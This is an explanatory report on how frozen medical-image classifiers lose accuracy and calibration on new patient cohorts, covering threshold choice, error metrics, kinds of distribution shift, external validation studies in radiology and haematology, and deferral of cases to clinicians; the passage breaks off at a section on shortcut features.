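# Frozen medical-imaging classifiers on new patient cohorts: accuracy loss, deferral and human oversight

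## What a frozen classifier is and how its errors are measured

A medical-image classifier is a program that takes an X-ray, a scan or a microscope slide and returns a score for one or more diseases. Developers usually train it on images from a few hospitals, freeze its parameters, and supply it to other hospitals, with different patients and machines. Its accuracy can change there even though the software stays the same. Hospitals rely on clinicians to catch the resulting errors, which works only if the unreliable cases reach someone who can judge them better than the classifier.

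One example is hChestXR, which the Istanbul company HeviAI trained on more than 300,000 chest X-rays to detect seven findings, including pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and pneumothorax (air around the lung). *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) reports how it performed on X-rays of 940 adults from three hospitals in Turkey and one in Bulgaria. None of these images had been used to develop it, and the researchers neither retrained it nor adjusted its settings. Radiologists determined the correct answers from a CT scan of the same patient, and counted a finding only if they could also see it on the X-ray. The software flagged 84% of the pleural effusions but only 64% of the cases of atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). Testing a finished model on patients from a site that supplied no training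 data is called external validation.

### From image to decision

*Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* (Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues, 2025) describes how a chest X-ray system studied in Munich processes an image. The software first rescales the X-ray to a fixed grid of at most 1,025 pixels on the longer side and maps brightness onto a range from 0 to 1. A neural network, which is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants (the weights) come from training, then uses the pixel values to compute a score for each finding. Finally, the software compares the score $s(x)$ of an image $x$ with a threshold $\tau$ and raises an alert if $s(x) \geq \tau$.

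A frozen classifier is a trained model whose weights, and usually its threshold, stay fixed in use. Changing the threshold changes the errors even when the weights stay the same. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, screened 52,835 people in Uganda for tuberculosis with the program qXR. They estimated that, at the manufacturer's recommended threshold of 0.5, qXR flagged 79.1% of people with tuberculosis and did not flag 94.8% of those without it. At a threshold of 0.1, the estimates were 89.9% and 83.6%.

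Thresholds also don't carry over between products. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 commercial programs on X-rays from the same 774 South Africans. Among people with confirmed tuberculosis, the median score was 0.95 on one product and 0.45 on another, so a threshold of 0.5 would miss at least half the cases on the second. The World Health Organization advises against using one threshold everywhere.

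Some screening programmes therefore keep the network and adjust the threshold themselves. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme in Manila that started with a threshold of 25 on a scale of 0 to 100, because that roughly matched how often the local radiologists sent people for a sputum test. Two weeks later the programme raised it to 28 because the laboratory could not keep up, and after about eight months it raised it to 32. The share of people whose score led to a referral fell from 37.5% (of only 88 people) to 24.7%.

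### Fixed products and frozen encoders

In a fully fixed product, the hospital cannot inspect or change any step between the image and the alert. hChestXR returned a yes or no for each finding, with a box drawn on the image. Basar and colleagues did not have access to the underlying scores, so they could not calculate how a different threshold would have performed.

The other common arrangement splits the chain in two. A frozen encoder is a pretrained network that turns an image into a feature vector, a long list of numbers $z = f(x)$, and that nobody updates afterwards. A small classifier sits on top, often no more than a weighted sum:

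$$s(x) = \sigma(w \cdot z + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Only $w$ and $b$ are trained on the task at hand, which takes far fewer labelled images than training a whole network. RETFound, trained on a large set of retinal images without disease labels, is one such encoder.

Feature vectors from a frozen encoder can still contain information about the scanner that took the image. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, used feature vectors from several pretrained networks to check whether a batch of mammograms came from a different mix of scanners. With 250 examinations per batch, the check succeeded at least 80% of the time. Any small classifier trained on those vectors can use the same information.

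A hospital that sees either arrangement go wrong often cannot retrain it. With a closed product, the hospital lacks the weights. *Navigating Distribution Shifts in Medical Image Analysis* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2024) adds that the original training data may be unavailable, privacy rules limit what hospitals may share, and joint training requires an agreement between institutions. With a frozen encoder, the hospital could avoid some of these obstacles by refitting $w$ and $b$ on its own patients, but it would still need labels, which are scarce and slow to obtain. In breast screening, the biopsy result arrives long after the classifier has scored the image. Rarer findings also yield few positive cases. The 940 patients in Turkey and Bulgaria had 21 visible pneumothoraces between them.

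Even choosing a new threshold properly can take too much work. The WHO's special programme for tropical disease research publishes a toolkit for doing so. Carnimeo and colleagues considered it the most rigorous method available but impractical for some programmes, because using it amounts to a research study. Manufacturers also have a regulatory reason to leave a cleared model unchanged.

### Counting errors

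Every case ends up in one of four boxes. A true positive (TP) is a diseased case that the software flags and a false negative (FN) one that it misses; a false positive (FP) is a healthy case that it flags and a true negative (TN) one that it passes. Three ratios follow:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN+FP} \qquad \text{PPV} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the software flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it passes. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct. A clinician looking at an alert does not know whether the patient has the disease, so PPV is the figure that matters for deciding what to do next. PPV can be low even when sensitivity and specificity are high. For pneumothorax, hChestXR had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. It flagged 19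 of the 21 patients with pneumothorax and, going by the rounded specificity, about 18 of the 919 without it, so about half of its pneumothorax alerts were wrong.

All three ratios depend on the threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, does not. It is the chance that a random diseased case gets a higher score than a random healthy one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{+} > s_{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{+} = s_{-})$$

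An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means perfect ranking. Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, halving every score does not change it. This makes AUC convenient for comparing models but nearly useless for checking a threshold. For example, if every diseased patient scores 0.2 and every healthy patient scores 0.1, the AUC is 1, but software with a threshold of 0.5 flags nobody.

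That example lacks calibration. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its predictions that are correct, so that about 80% of the cases with a confidence of 80% are right. Many commercial scores are not designed to be calibrated. Among the Ugandan participants who scored 0.9 or more on qXR and had a valid sputum test, 23.7% tested positive for tuberculosis. Sung and colleagues point out that the scores are meant to distinguish people with the disease from people without it and do not work as probabilities.

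The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ cases into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group $b$, and average the gaps, weighting each by the group's size $n_b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

If 100 cases carry a confidence of 0.9 and 75 are right, and another 100 carry 0.6 and 60 are right, the ECE is (0.15 + 0) / 2 = 0.075. The common form of ECE uses only the confidence in the predicted label. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) shows that, with several diseases, a model can have a low ECE while its scores for the remaining classes are miscalibrated. A model would also have an ECE of zero if it gave every case the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, but nobody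 could use that confidence to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Four kinds of shift

A cohort is a set of patients and their images, defined by where, when and by what rules they were gathered. The source is the cohort a model was trained on, and the target is the new one. Distribution shift is any difference between them in images, patients, disease rates or labelling. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) sorts these differences by which link changes in the chain from patient to image to label. In this report, $Z$ is the patient's actual anatomy, $X$ is the image and $Y$ is the label.

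**Acquisition shift** is a change in $P(X \mid Z)$, so the same body yields a different image. Castro and colleagues describe a model trained on brain scans from a powerful research magnet and then used on scans from ordinary hospital magnets. Missaoui, Saadaoui and colleagues (2026) report in *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* that tube voltage and slice thickness have similar effects in CT. In pathology, differences in staining cause the shift. A software update that sharpens the image is also enough to cause it, and the maker of the classifier may never hear of the update.

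A frozen classifier's accuracy at a fixed threshold can fall with little change in its AUC. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) trained a breast cancer classifier, set its threshold on images from one manufacturer's scanner, and applied it unchanged to images from three others. The ranking of cases largely held up, but on one of the new scanners, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (0 for guessing, 1 for perfection) was only 0.295. It rose to 0.651 after they realigned the scores with the original distribution, without changing their order. They also report an ECE of 0.13 on the original scanner and 0.29 on unseen data before realignment. The scanner with the large loss was in Hungary and the original one in Britain, so the patients differed too, and the change of scanner may not explain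 all of the loss.

A similar drift occurs in prostate MRI between institutions that use the same vendor's equipment. In *Application of a validated prostate MRI deep learning system*, thresholds chosen to give at least 90% sensitivity on one dataset gave sensitivities from 74% to 97% across the datasets.

**Population shift** is a change in $P(Z)$, meaning that patients' bodies differ because of age, sex, ancestry or general health. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* tested a model developed at Duke University on patients at Emory University, who were younger and more often Black. In theory, population shift is the mildest kind of shift. Castro and colleagues argue that a good enough model transfers intact if the source contained the sorts of patient found in the target, but that there is no guarantee for patients unlike any in the source.

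Sensitivity can differ between patient groups in the same building. At its default threshold, the Munich system flagged 76.3% of pleural effusions in inpatients and 46.8% in outpatients. These figures are rough because the reference was one radiologist's reading of 200 X-rays from each group, but the gap is wide. A plausible reason is that inpatients have larger effusions. Castro and colleagues would call this manifestation shift, a fifth kind of shift in which the disease itself takes a different form in the body.

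**Labelling shift**, which Castro and colleagues call annotation shift, is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, meaning that the same image would get a different label. Two hospitals may grade on different scales, or one may have senior radiologists label its images while the other uses trainees. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes that diagnostic criteria also change over time. The measured accuracy of a model that learned the old labels then falls, even though the patients and images are the same. The only sure remedy is to relabel the images.

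Measured accuracy also depends on how researchers fill in missing labels. In Uganda, people with very low scores had no sputum test, so Sung and colleagues assumed that 0.1% of them had tuberculosis. Had they assumed 0.3%, the estimated sensitivity at the 0.5 threshold would have been 65.6% instead of 79.1%.

**Prevalence shift** is a change in $P(Y)$, the share of patients with the disease, while diseased and healthy cases each look as they did before. The breast-mass study had plenty of it: 36 of the 78 Duke test cases were malignant, 27 of 103 at Emory, and 447 of 449 in a third dataset. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC are all defined within the diseased and healthy groups, so a pure prevalence shift leaves them alone. PPV mixes the groups. Take a classifier with sensitivity and specificity of 90% and give it 10,000 patients:

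| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients | 1,000 | 100 |
| True positives | 900 | 90 |
| Healthy patients | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| False positives | 900 | 990 |
| PPV | 900 / 1,800 = 50% | 90 / 1,080 ≈ 8% |

The share of alerts that are correct falls from one in two to one in twelve. Overall accuracy is 90% in both columns, so it doesn't reflect this drop.

Calibration fails by the same arithmetic. If a model is calibrated at prevalence $\pi_s$, a case to which it gives probability $p_s$ has a true probability $p_t$ at the new prevalence $\pi_t$, where

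$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{p_s}{1-p_s} \times \frac{\pi_t/(1-\pi_t)}{\pi_s/(1-\pi_s)}$$

Put in 50%, 10% and 1%, and the stated 50% should be about 8%.

Disease is often much more common in study samples than in the clinic, and *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) warns against calculating PPV from such samples. A third of the South African sample had tuberculosis. A program that met the WHO's targets for such a test, 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, would have a PPV of 60% in that sample. Its PPV would be about 6% at the 2% prevalence that Qin and colleagues used to model real screening.

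Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured the effect on 30 medical image tasks. They developed each model against balanced test data and then made one class up to ten times as common as another. Calibration error generally grew with the imbalance, and thresholds tuned on the balanced data were no longer the best. AUC remained stable, as theory predicts. Correcting the scores for the new prevalence cut the average cost of errors by 25% and required only an estimate of that prevalence, with no new labels. Of 53 papers that used the same datasets, only one mentioned recalibration.

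This correction assumes that only the prevalence has changed. The score realignment that helped the mammography classifier assumes the opposite, that the images have changed and the prevalence has not. A new scanner and a rise in disease can shift the scores in the same direction, and Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues warn that the wrong correction can make a model perform worse than no correction. New hospitals tend to differ from the original ones in several ways at once. In *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022), a skin-disease dataset from American clinics differed from its counterpart from Australia and New Zealand in equipment, demographics, disease rates and season.

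Even when nobody can correct the model, a hospital can choose which of its predictions to use. Deferral means passing a case to a clinician instead of acting on the model's prediction. To be useful, deferral needs a signal that identifies likely errors and a clinician who does better than the model on those cases. Researchers judge the signal with a risk-coverage curve.

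## Tests on patients from other hospitals

The number of cases a hospital should defer depends on how often the classifier errs there. The usual way to measure this is external validation on stored images, which treats the diagnoses on file as correct. Most classifiers lose some accuracy in such tests. Estimates of the loss vary widely, partly because studies differ in which patients they include, who labelled the images and what they measure.

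### What the reviews found

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, compared the internal and external results of 86 algorithms from 83 studies. Internal results come from new patients at the hospitals that supplied the training data. Of the 86 algorithms, 70 did worse on external data, 42 by at least a modest amount and 21 substantially, according to Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, give 0.10 in AUC as the threshold for a substantial loss.

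*Radiology artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Judge and colleagues, 2022), a review known as RAISE, covered 535 papers from 2015 to 2019. Only 109 of them tested a model at an outside institution, and 77 of those allowed a direct comparison with internal results. Performance fell by 6% on average, and the changes ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. Performance fell by more than 10% in 17 of the 77 studies (22%). The other review found a substantial loss in a similar share of algorithms (24%).

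The 6% is a rough figure because it mixes different measures. The largest group of papers in RAISE dealt with segmentation (outlining an organ or a tumour), which researchers score by how well two outlines overlap. A 6% loss of overlap is hard to compare with a 6% loss of AUC. Yu and colleagues faced a similar mixture of measures and could not pool their results into one number.

Both reviews may also understate the loss, because teams with poor external results have less reason to publish them. Kelly and colleagues suspected this because so many published models did well on both internal and external tests. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* is a meta-analysis of 14 studies on age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease. The nine studies with external validation had a pooled sensitivity of 91% and specificity of 94%, compared with 90% and 91% for the five without it.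 If external tests are harder, the first group should have scored lower. Selective publication could explain why it didn't, but perhaps better teams are also more likely to run external tests. The six studies with vendor involvement also reported higher specificity than the other eight (96% against 88%), though chance could explain the gap (p = 0.07).

Studies often omit the results needed to calculate the accuracy loss. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* reviewed 13 studies of three-dimensional mammography, and only one reported both internal and external results.

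Some algorithms did better on external data, but Yu and colleagues advise against taking this as proof that a model generalizes. The largest gain in their review came on a public set of breast ultrasound images that contained very straightforward examples. Text or markers on an image can also reveal the diagnosis.

It isn't clear how much adding training data would help. *How well does imaging AI perform in the real world?*, by Ridley, quotes Eric Oermann of Mount Sinai Health System, who thinks the most direct remedy is probably to train on the full range of patients and imaging protocols. Yet Yu and colleagues found no significant link between external performance and the size of the training set or the number of hospitals that supplied it. Suleman and colleagues found smaller losses after training at several centres, but they had only six studies, and one of their two examples looks like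 a mistake. They report that a prostate MRI program's AUC fell from 0.95 internally to 0.91 externally, but Diagnostic Imaging (2025) gives 0.91 as the program's AUC and 0.95 as the radiologists'.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) was one of the first large tests in radiology of whether such networks work at other hospitals. The researchers knew of no earlier study that had checked this. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and used the Indiana images only for testing. For each test set they chose the threshold that flagged 95% of the pneumonia cases, as a screening programme might.

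| Training data | External test | AUC, internal → external | Specificity, internal → external |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 0.750 → 0.695 | 0.247 → 0.212 |
| NIH | Indiana | 0.750 → 0.725 | 0.247 → 0.182 |
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 0.802 → 0.717 | 0.432 → 0.175 |
| Mount Sinai | Indiana | 0.802 → 0.756 | 0.432 → 0.090 |
| Both | Indiana | 0.931 → 0.815 | 0.706 → 0.230 |

AUC was lower at the outside hospital in all five comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in three: the NIH model tested at Mount Sinai, the Mount Sinai model tested at NIH, and the pooled model tested in Indiana. The other two tests may have been too small for the difference to reach significance. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so an AUC of 0.756 there has a 95% confidence interval from 0.674 to 0.838.

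The largest of the five losses, 0.116, is also the most misleading. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the X-rays carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at NIH, so ranking the pooled X-rays by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.861. Within each hospital, the pooled model's AUC was only 0.805 and 0.733. Its 0.815 in Indiana is therefore about as good as its performance within the two hospitals. The 0.931 was inflated because the hospitals' pneumonia rates differed and a network can recognize the hospital from the image.

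The labels differed too. Software assigned the Mount Sinai labels from radiologists' written reports, and it counted an X-ray as positive even when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. In Indiana, curators read the reports and assigned the labels by hand. Some of the measured loss may therefore come from the difference in labelling. In RAISE, 66% of the papers took the correct answer from a radiologist's report and only 9% from pathology. The patients also differed, as most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all of the Indiana ones came from outpatients.

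### Why specificity can fall further than AUC

The Mount Sinai model's AUC did not fall by a statistically significant amount in Indiana, but its specificity at the threshold used fell from 43% to 9%, which means it would flag about nine out of ten people without pneumonia. AUC summarizes how well the model ranks patients across all possible thresholds, while a hospital uses only one.

A few difficult cases can produce this gap. Suppose that at one hospital, all 100 diseased patients score higher than every healthy patient, so the AUC is 1. At a new hospital, 10 of the 100 diseased patients have subtler disease, and their scores are spread evenly among those of the healthy patients. The AUC falls only to 0.95, because the other 90 still outrank every healthy patient and the 10 outrank half the healthy patients on average. But to flag 95 of the 100 diseased patients, the new hospital has to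 set the threshold low enough to catch five of those 10. That threshold also flags half the healthy patients, so specificity falls from 100% to 50%.

Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its threshold depended on one or two unusual X-rays, and the 9% figure is unreliable. The fall to 17.5% at NIH is based on many more cases.

Zech and colleagues could also choose a new threshold at each site because they had the labels. A hospital that installs a frozen product usually keeps the original threshold, even though the model's scores can shift relative to it. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports a test of fixed thresholds with three models trained at Duke. The researchers set each model's threshold to miss fewer than 20% of the cancers in the Duke test set, then used it unchanged on images from Emory and from iCAD, a company that sells mammography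 software.

| Model | AUC, Duke → Emory | Specificity, Duke → Emory | Sensitivity, Duke → Emory | Sensitivity, iCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAIA-BL | 0.84 → 0.74 | 57% → 14% | 83% → 96% | 89% |
| ProtoPNet | 0.88 → 0.69 | 81% → 46% | 81% → 81% | 66% |
| VGG-16 | 0.88 → 0.80 | 83% → 43% | 81% → 96% | 70% |

AUC fell by 0.12 on average. That average covers all three models; IAIA-BL, the interpretable model in the title, lost 0.10. The confidence intervals for Duke and Emory overlapped for every model, so the AUC result alone is weak evidence of any loss. The change in specificity is much larger. VGG-16 passed 35 of 42 benign images at Duke and 33 of 76 at Emory. Its sensitivity rose at the same time, so part of the change looks like a general upward drift in the scores. On the iCAD images the same threshold missed 30% of the cancers. One fixed threshold therefore gave too many false alarms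 at one site and too many misses at another. (Specificity at iCAD means nothing, because only two of the masses were benign.)

The patients also differed from ordinary screening patients, because the researchers included only masses with a biopsy result, a box already drawn around the mass, and a label for the shape of its edge. This left 58 women from Emory's large database. The edge labels were unreliable for comparing sites, since a single radiologist had labelled all the Duke images and several had labelled those from the other sites. The models' AUC fell much further for classifying the edge (from 0.95 to 0.63 for IAIA-BL) than for cancer, and disagreement between radiologists may explain much of that drop. The cancer results are more reliable because a biopsy settles whether a mass is cancer.

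False alarms often increase first because developers usually prioritize high sensitivity and therefore set a low threshold. Many healthy patients have scores near that threshold, so a small upward drift in scores pushes many of them over it. False alarms can also occur when patients without the disease have something that resembles it. *External validation of an AI-Based fracture detection tool* (2026), a study of hip and pelvic X-rays at several centres, found notably lower specificity in patients with old fractures. In *Hip fracture detection on radiographs using an artificial intelligence-based support tool* (2026), the software on its own had a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 73%, while eight junior doctors working without it had an average specificity of 90%.

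Suleman and colleagues conclude that specificity often declined more than sensitivity, but in two of the studies they reviewed, of a COVID-19 classifier and a detector of throat tumours, specificity rose and sensitivity fell. Their main example of the decline in specificity is a program that detects neck fractures on CT. Its specificity fell from 94% to 70% in older trauma patients, while its sensitivity barely changed. They rated that study at high risk of bias because its researchers had picked 50 cases with a fracture and 50 without.

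### Fractures and prostate cancer

A commercial product can perform well overall and still fail at part of its task. AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* (2026) describes a study of RBfracture, made by the Danish company Radiobotics, at academic hospitals in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands. The researchers included 500 consecutive adults with a suspected limb fracture from each hospital, which reflects daily work better than hand-picked images. Sensitivity ranged from 80% to 86% and specificity from 93% to 96%, with no significant difference between hospitals. An earlier report, AuntMinnieEurope's *Dutch-led study shows AI's accuracy for fracture detection* (2025), gives AUCs of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.95.

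For wrists, hands and fingers, however, the device's sensitivity was 75% at one hospital and 91% and 94% at the other two. Staff who saw only the first hospital's overall figure would not know that the device missed a quarter of these fractures there. The researchers concluded that the device may need to be validated locally and possibly adjusted for particular body parts.

The largest recent test concerns prostate MRI. Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI*, set out the plan for a program called PI-CAI-2B, with training scans from 26 cities in 14 countries. They tested it on three outside cohorts. PRIME consisted of men with suspected cancer in 11 countries. STHLM3-MRI and IP1-PROSTAGRAM were screening trials in Stockholm and in and around London. Hall (2026), in *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI*, gives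 the results:

| Cohort | Patients | AUC | At a high-specificity threshold, compared with radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | 476 | 0.86 | not given |
| STHLM3-MRI | 1,108 | 0.89 | 26% more high-grade cancers found, more than twice the unnecessary biopsies |
| IP1-PROSTAGRAM | 390 | 0.84 | similar number of cancers found, 19% fewer unnecessary biopsies |

The Stockholm cohort, in which unnecessary biopsies doubled, also had the highest AUC. Saha and colleagues recommend that hospitals validate the program locally and keep monitoring it, because a gradual change in the mix of patients may affect its performance without anyone noticing.

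The comparison with radiologists has a weakness common to almost all tests of this kind. Doctors seldom take a biopsy when the MRI looks normal, and therefore about 33% of the men in PRIME, 67% in Stockholm and 59% in London had no tissue result or follow-up to show whether they had cancer. If the program flags one of these men, nobody knows whether it has found a missed cancer or raised a false alarm. Excluding them would have limited the test mainly to men whose scans already looked suspicious.

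The main measure was how often the program matched the diagnosis that the man received in normal care. In PRIME it did so in 83% of cases, against 67.4% for radiologists. The plan derives the radiologists' figure from an earlier experiment in which 62 radiologists read 400 scans from the Netherlands and Norway, so it is an estimate for an average reader rather than a measurement of the doctors who treated these men. If a man had no biopsy, at least two expert radiologists had to agree that he was clear, so the program would count as correct if it missed the same cancer they did.

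The three outside cohorts also excluded men previously diagnosed with prostate cancer. This matters because these men also have MRI scans, often during active surveillance, in which doctors monitor a cancer without treating it. *Can an Emerging AI Software for Prostate MRI Offer Consistent Performance* (Hall, 2026) describes a test of prostate MRI software on 600 patients. The AUC was 0.813 overall but significantly lower for men under active surveillance.

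Tests on outside scans are still uncommon in this field. Shea, Wesolowski and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world assessment of a deep learning neural network algorithm*, state that none of the more than 30 studies since PROSTATEx, a public competition, used truly external images. They must be counting strictly, because Yilmaz, Harmon and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of a previously developed deep learning-based prostate lesion detection algorithm*, tested a model on scans from outside centres. Their study was unusually informative because the same men also had a scan at the researchers' own hospital. The model performed modestly on the outside scans. It detected larger lesions more often, and it detected more lesions when the diffusion images, which show how freely water moves through tissue, were of better quality.

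### Fifteen frozen encoders on blood cells

All of these studies tested complete models. A hospital or company that builds a small classifier on a frozen encoder must also choose the encoder, and usually goes by its accuracy on the data at hand. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) tested whether that works for white blood cells. They trained a weighted-sum classifier on each of 15 frozen encoders to tell five cell types apart. Some of the encoders had been trained on blood cells, some on tissue slides and some on general images. The classifiers were trained on Acevedo, a public set of 10,298 images, and tested on Matek, MLL23 and Raabin, three public sets from different equipment. Raabin includes smartphone pictures taken through a microscope.

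Their main measure was macro-F1. For each cell type $c$, the F1 score combines missed cells and false alarms, and macro-F1 is the plain average over the five types:

$$F1_c = \frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c + FP_c + FN_c} \qquad \text{macro-}F1 = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{c} F1_c$$

A perfect classifier scores 1. Rare types count as much as common ones, so a classifier that misses every basophil, the rarest of the five types in normal blood, can score at most 0.8.

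On held-out Acevedo images, all 15 encoders scored between 0.98 and 0.997. On the other sets the scores collapsed, as a selection shows:

| Encoder | Trained on | Acevedo (source) | Matek | MLL23 | Raabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedDino | blood cells | 0.994 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 0.450 |
| DinoBloom-S | blood cells | 0.995 | 0.613 | 0.671 | 0.341 |
| DINOv2-B | general images | 0.991 | 0.595 | 0.650 | 0.444 |
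| Lunit-DINO | tissue slides | 0.995 | 0.409 | 0.609 | 0.288 |
| DinoBloom-L | blood cells | 0.997 | 0.648 | 0.552 | 0.385 |
| Phikon | tissue slides | 0.995 | 0.448 | 0.410 | 0.265 |

Sharma and Tapadiva summarize the loss as 34–72%, but their individual results range from 29% for RedDino on MLL23 to 75% for a small general encoder on Raabin. They also trained an ordinary network from scratch on the Acevedo images. It scored lower than all 15 encoders on MLL23 (0.255) and Raabin (0.096), but higher than 10 of them on Matek (0.584).

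The ranking of encoders also changed. DinoBloom-L ranked first on the source but tenth on MLL23, where choosing it for its source score would have lost 0.15 of macro-F1 compared with RedDino. The same choice would have lost nothing on Matek. When the researchers repeated the test with each of the four sets as the source, the best encoder on the source was not the best on the other set in 8 of the 12 pairings. Source scores all fell between 0.98 and 0.997, so they did little to separate the encoders. DinoBloom-L ranked so low on MLL23 partly because the test used small images for every encoder. At its larger default image size, it would have ranked near the middle, still behind RedDino and a smaller DinoBloom model.

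On MLL23, the middle-sized DinoBloom correctly identified only 16% of lymphocytes and misclassified 57% as neutrophils. DINOv2-B, which has no special training on blood images, correctly identified 82%.

Two features of the data limit these results. First, the public sets do not consistently identify patients, so Sharma and Tapadiva divided the source by image. Cells from one patient could therefore be in both the training and the test part, which would inflate the source scores and exaggerate the fall. Second, the DinoBloom encoders were pretrained on images from all three target sets, and only Acevedo was new to them. This should have helped them on the targets. In a separate experiment, training a general encoder further on labelled Matek images raised its score by 0.28 on Matek and 0.15 on MLL23. But DinoBloom did not consistently outscore the other encoders on the sets used in its pretraining,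 and the sets also differ in difficulty, so nobody can separate the effect of exposure from that of the equipment.

Calibration worsened along with accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.004 on the source data and 0.35 on the target data, where confidence exceeded accuracy by roughly 35 percentage points. A rule that defers only low-confidence cells would therefore miss many of the misclassified ones.

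The standard fix is temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw scores by a constant $T$ before turning them into probabilities. A $T$ above 1 lowers the confidence without changing the predicted cell type, so the wrong predictions remain but fewer of them have high confidence. Fitting $T$ on the source hardly helped (ECE 0.32), because the classifier was already calibrated there and $T$ came out close to 1. Fitting it on labelled target images brought ECE down to 0.07. Just 16 of these images were enough to reach 0.10, and 32 were enough to reach 0.09.

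### Correcting features without labels

Sharma and Tapadiva also tried to recover accuracy without labels. Much of the measurable change between sets was a shift in the average value of each feature. Subtracting the new batch's average is the obvious remedy, but it fails when one cell type dominates the batch. Suppose that on some feature neutrophils average +1 and lymphocytes −1 at the source, with the boundary between them at 0, and a new scanner adds 3 to every value. The two types then average 4 and 2. In an evenly mixed batch, the overall average is 3, and subtracting it restores +1 and −1. If 80% of the cells are neutrophils, the overall average is 3.6, and subtracting it leaves the neutrophils averaging +0.4, close enough to the boundary that many fall on the wrong side.

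Their alternative, class-balanced re-standardization, uses the classifier's own predictions to sort the cells into types. It averages the features within each predicted type, and then averages those results with equal weight:

$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \text{mean}\{z : \hat{c}(z) = c\}$$

Here $\hat{c}(z)$ is the predicted type of a cell with features $z$, and $C$ is the set of types that appear among the predictions. The method subtracts $\bar{\mu}$ from every feature vector and divides the result by the typical spread within a type. If the predictions were correct, $\bar{\mu}$ in the example would be (4 + 2) / 2 = 3 for any mixture.

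They tested it on six mixtures of cells from each of the three target sets, for 18 combinations in total. Plain subtraction lowered macro-F1 in 6 of them, including mixtures that resemble real blood. The balanced version raised the average macro-F1 over the 15 encoders in all 18, by 0.059 overall. An established method that corrects only for prevalence shift, the change in how common each cell type is described in the previous section, made results worse in all 18 because the images had changed too.

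The gain of 0.059 is small next to losses of 0.29 or more. With the true cell types, the gain would have been 0.098, so wrong predictions removed about two-fifths of the possible benefit. The correction also lowered scores in 29 of the 270 combinations of encoder, target and mixture. The researchers recommend batches of at least 32 cells, but even with 128 cells in proportions typical of normal blood, about a third of the batches did worse than with no correction. ECE fell only from 0.35 to 0.29, or to 0.25 with the source temperature added.

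Choosing an encoder without labels went worse. One method averages the predicted probabilities over all the new images and picks the encoder whose average is spread most evenly over the five cell types (the highest entropy). This penalizes a classifier that calls nearly everything a neutrophil. On evenly mixed images from MLL23, the method picked an encoder within 0.002 of the best. On realistic mixtures, its choice fell 0.25 to 0.37 short of the best, compared with 0.12 to 0.15 when choosing by source accuracy. Most white cells in normal blood are neutrophils, so a good encoder should produce uneven predictions, and the method passes over it.

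## Experiments on why accuracy falls

External validation can show that a classifier does worse at a new hospital but not why, because the patients, machines and labels often all change at once. To find the cause, researchers change one of these and keep the rest the same, or look for cases where only one happened to change.

### Recognizing the hospital

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the source data but has no medical bearing on it. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) gives the chest drain as a typical example. Doctors insert drains to treat pneumothorax, so many X-rays with that label show a drain, and a network can score well by detecting drains. It may then miss untreated patients, who need the alert most.

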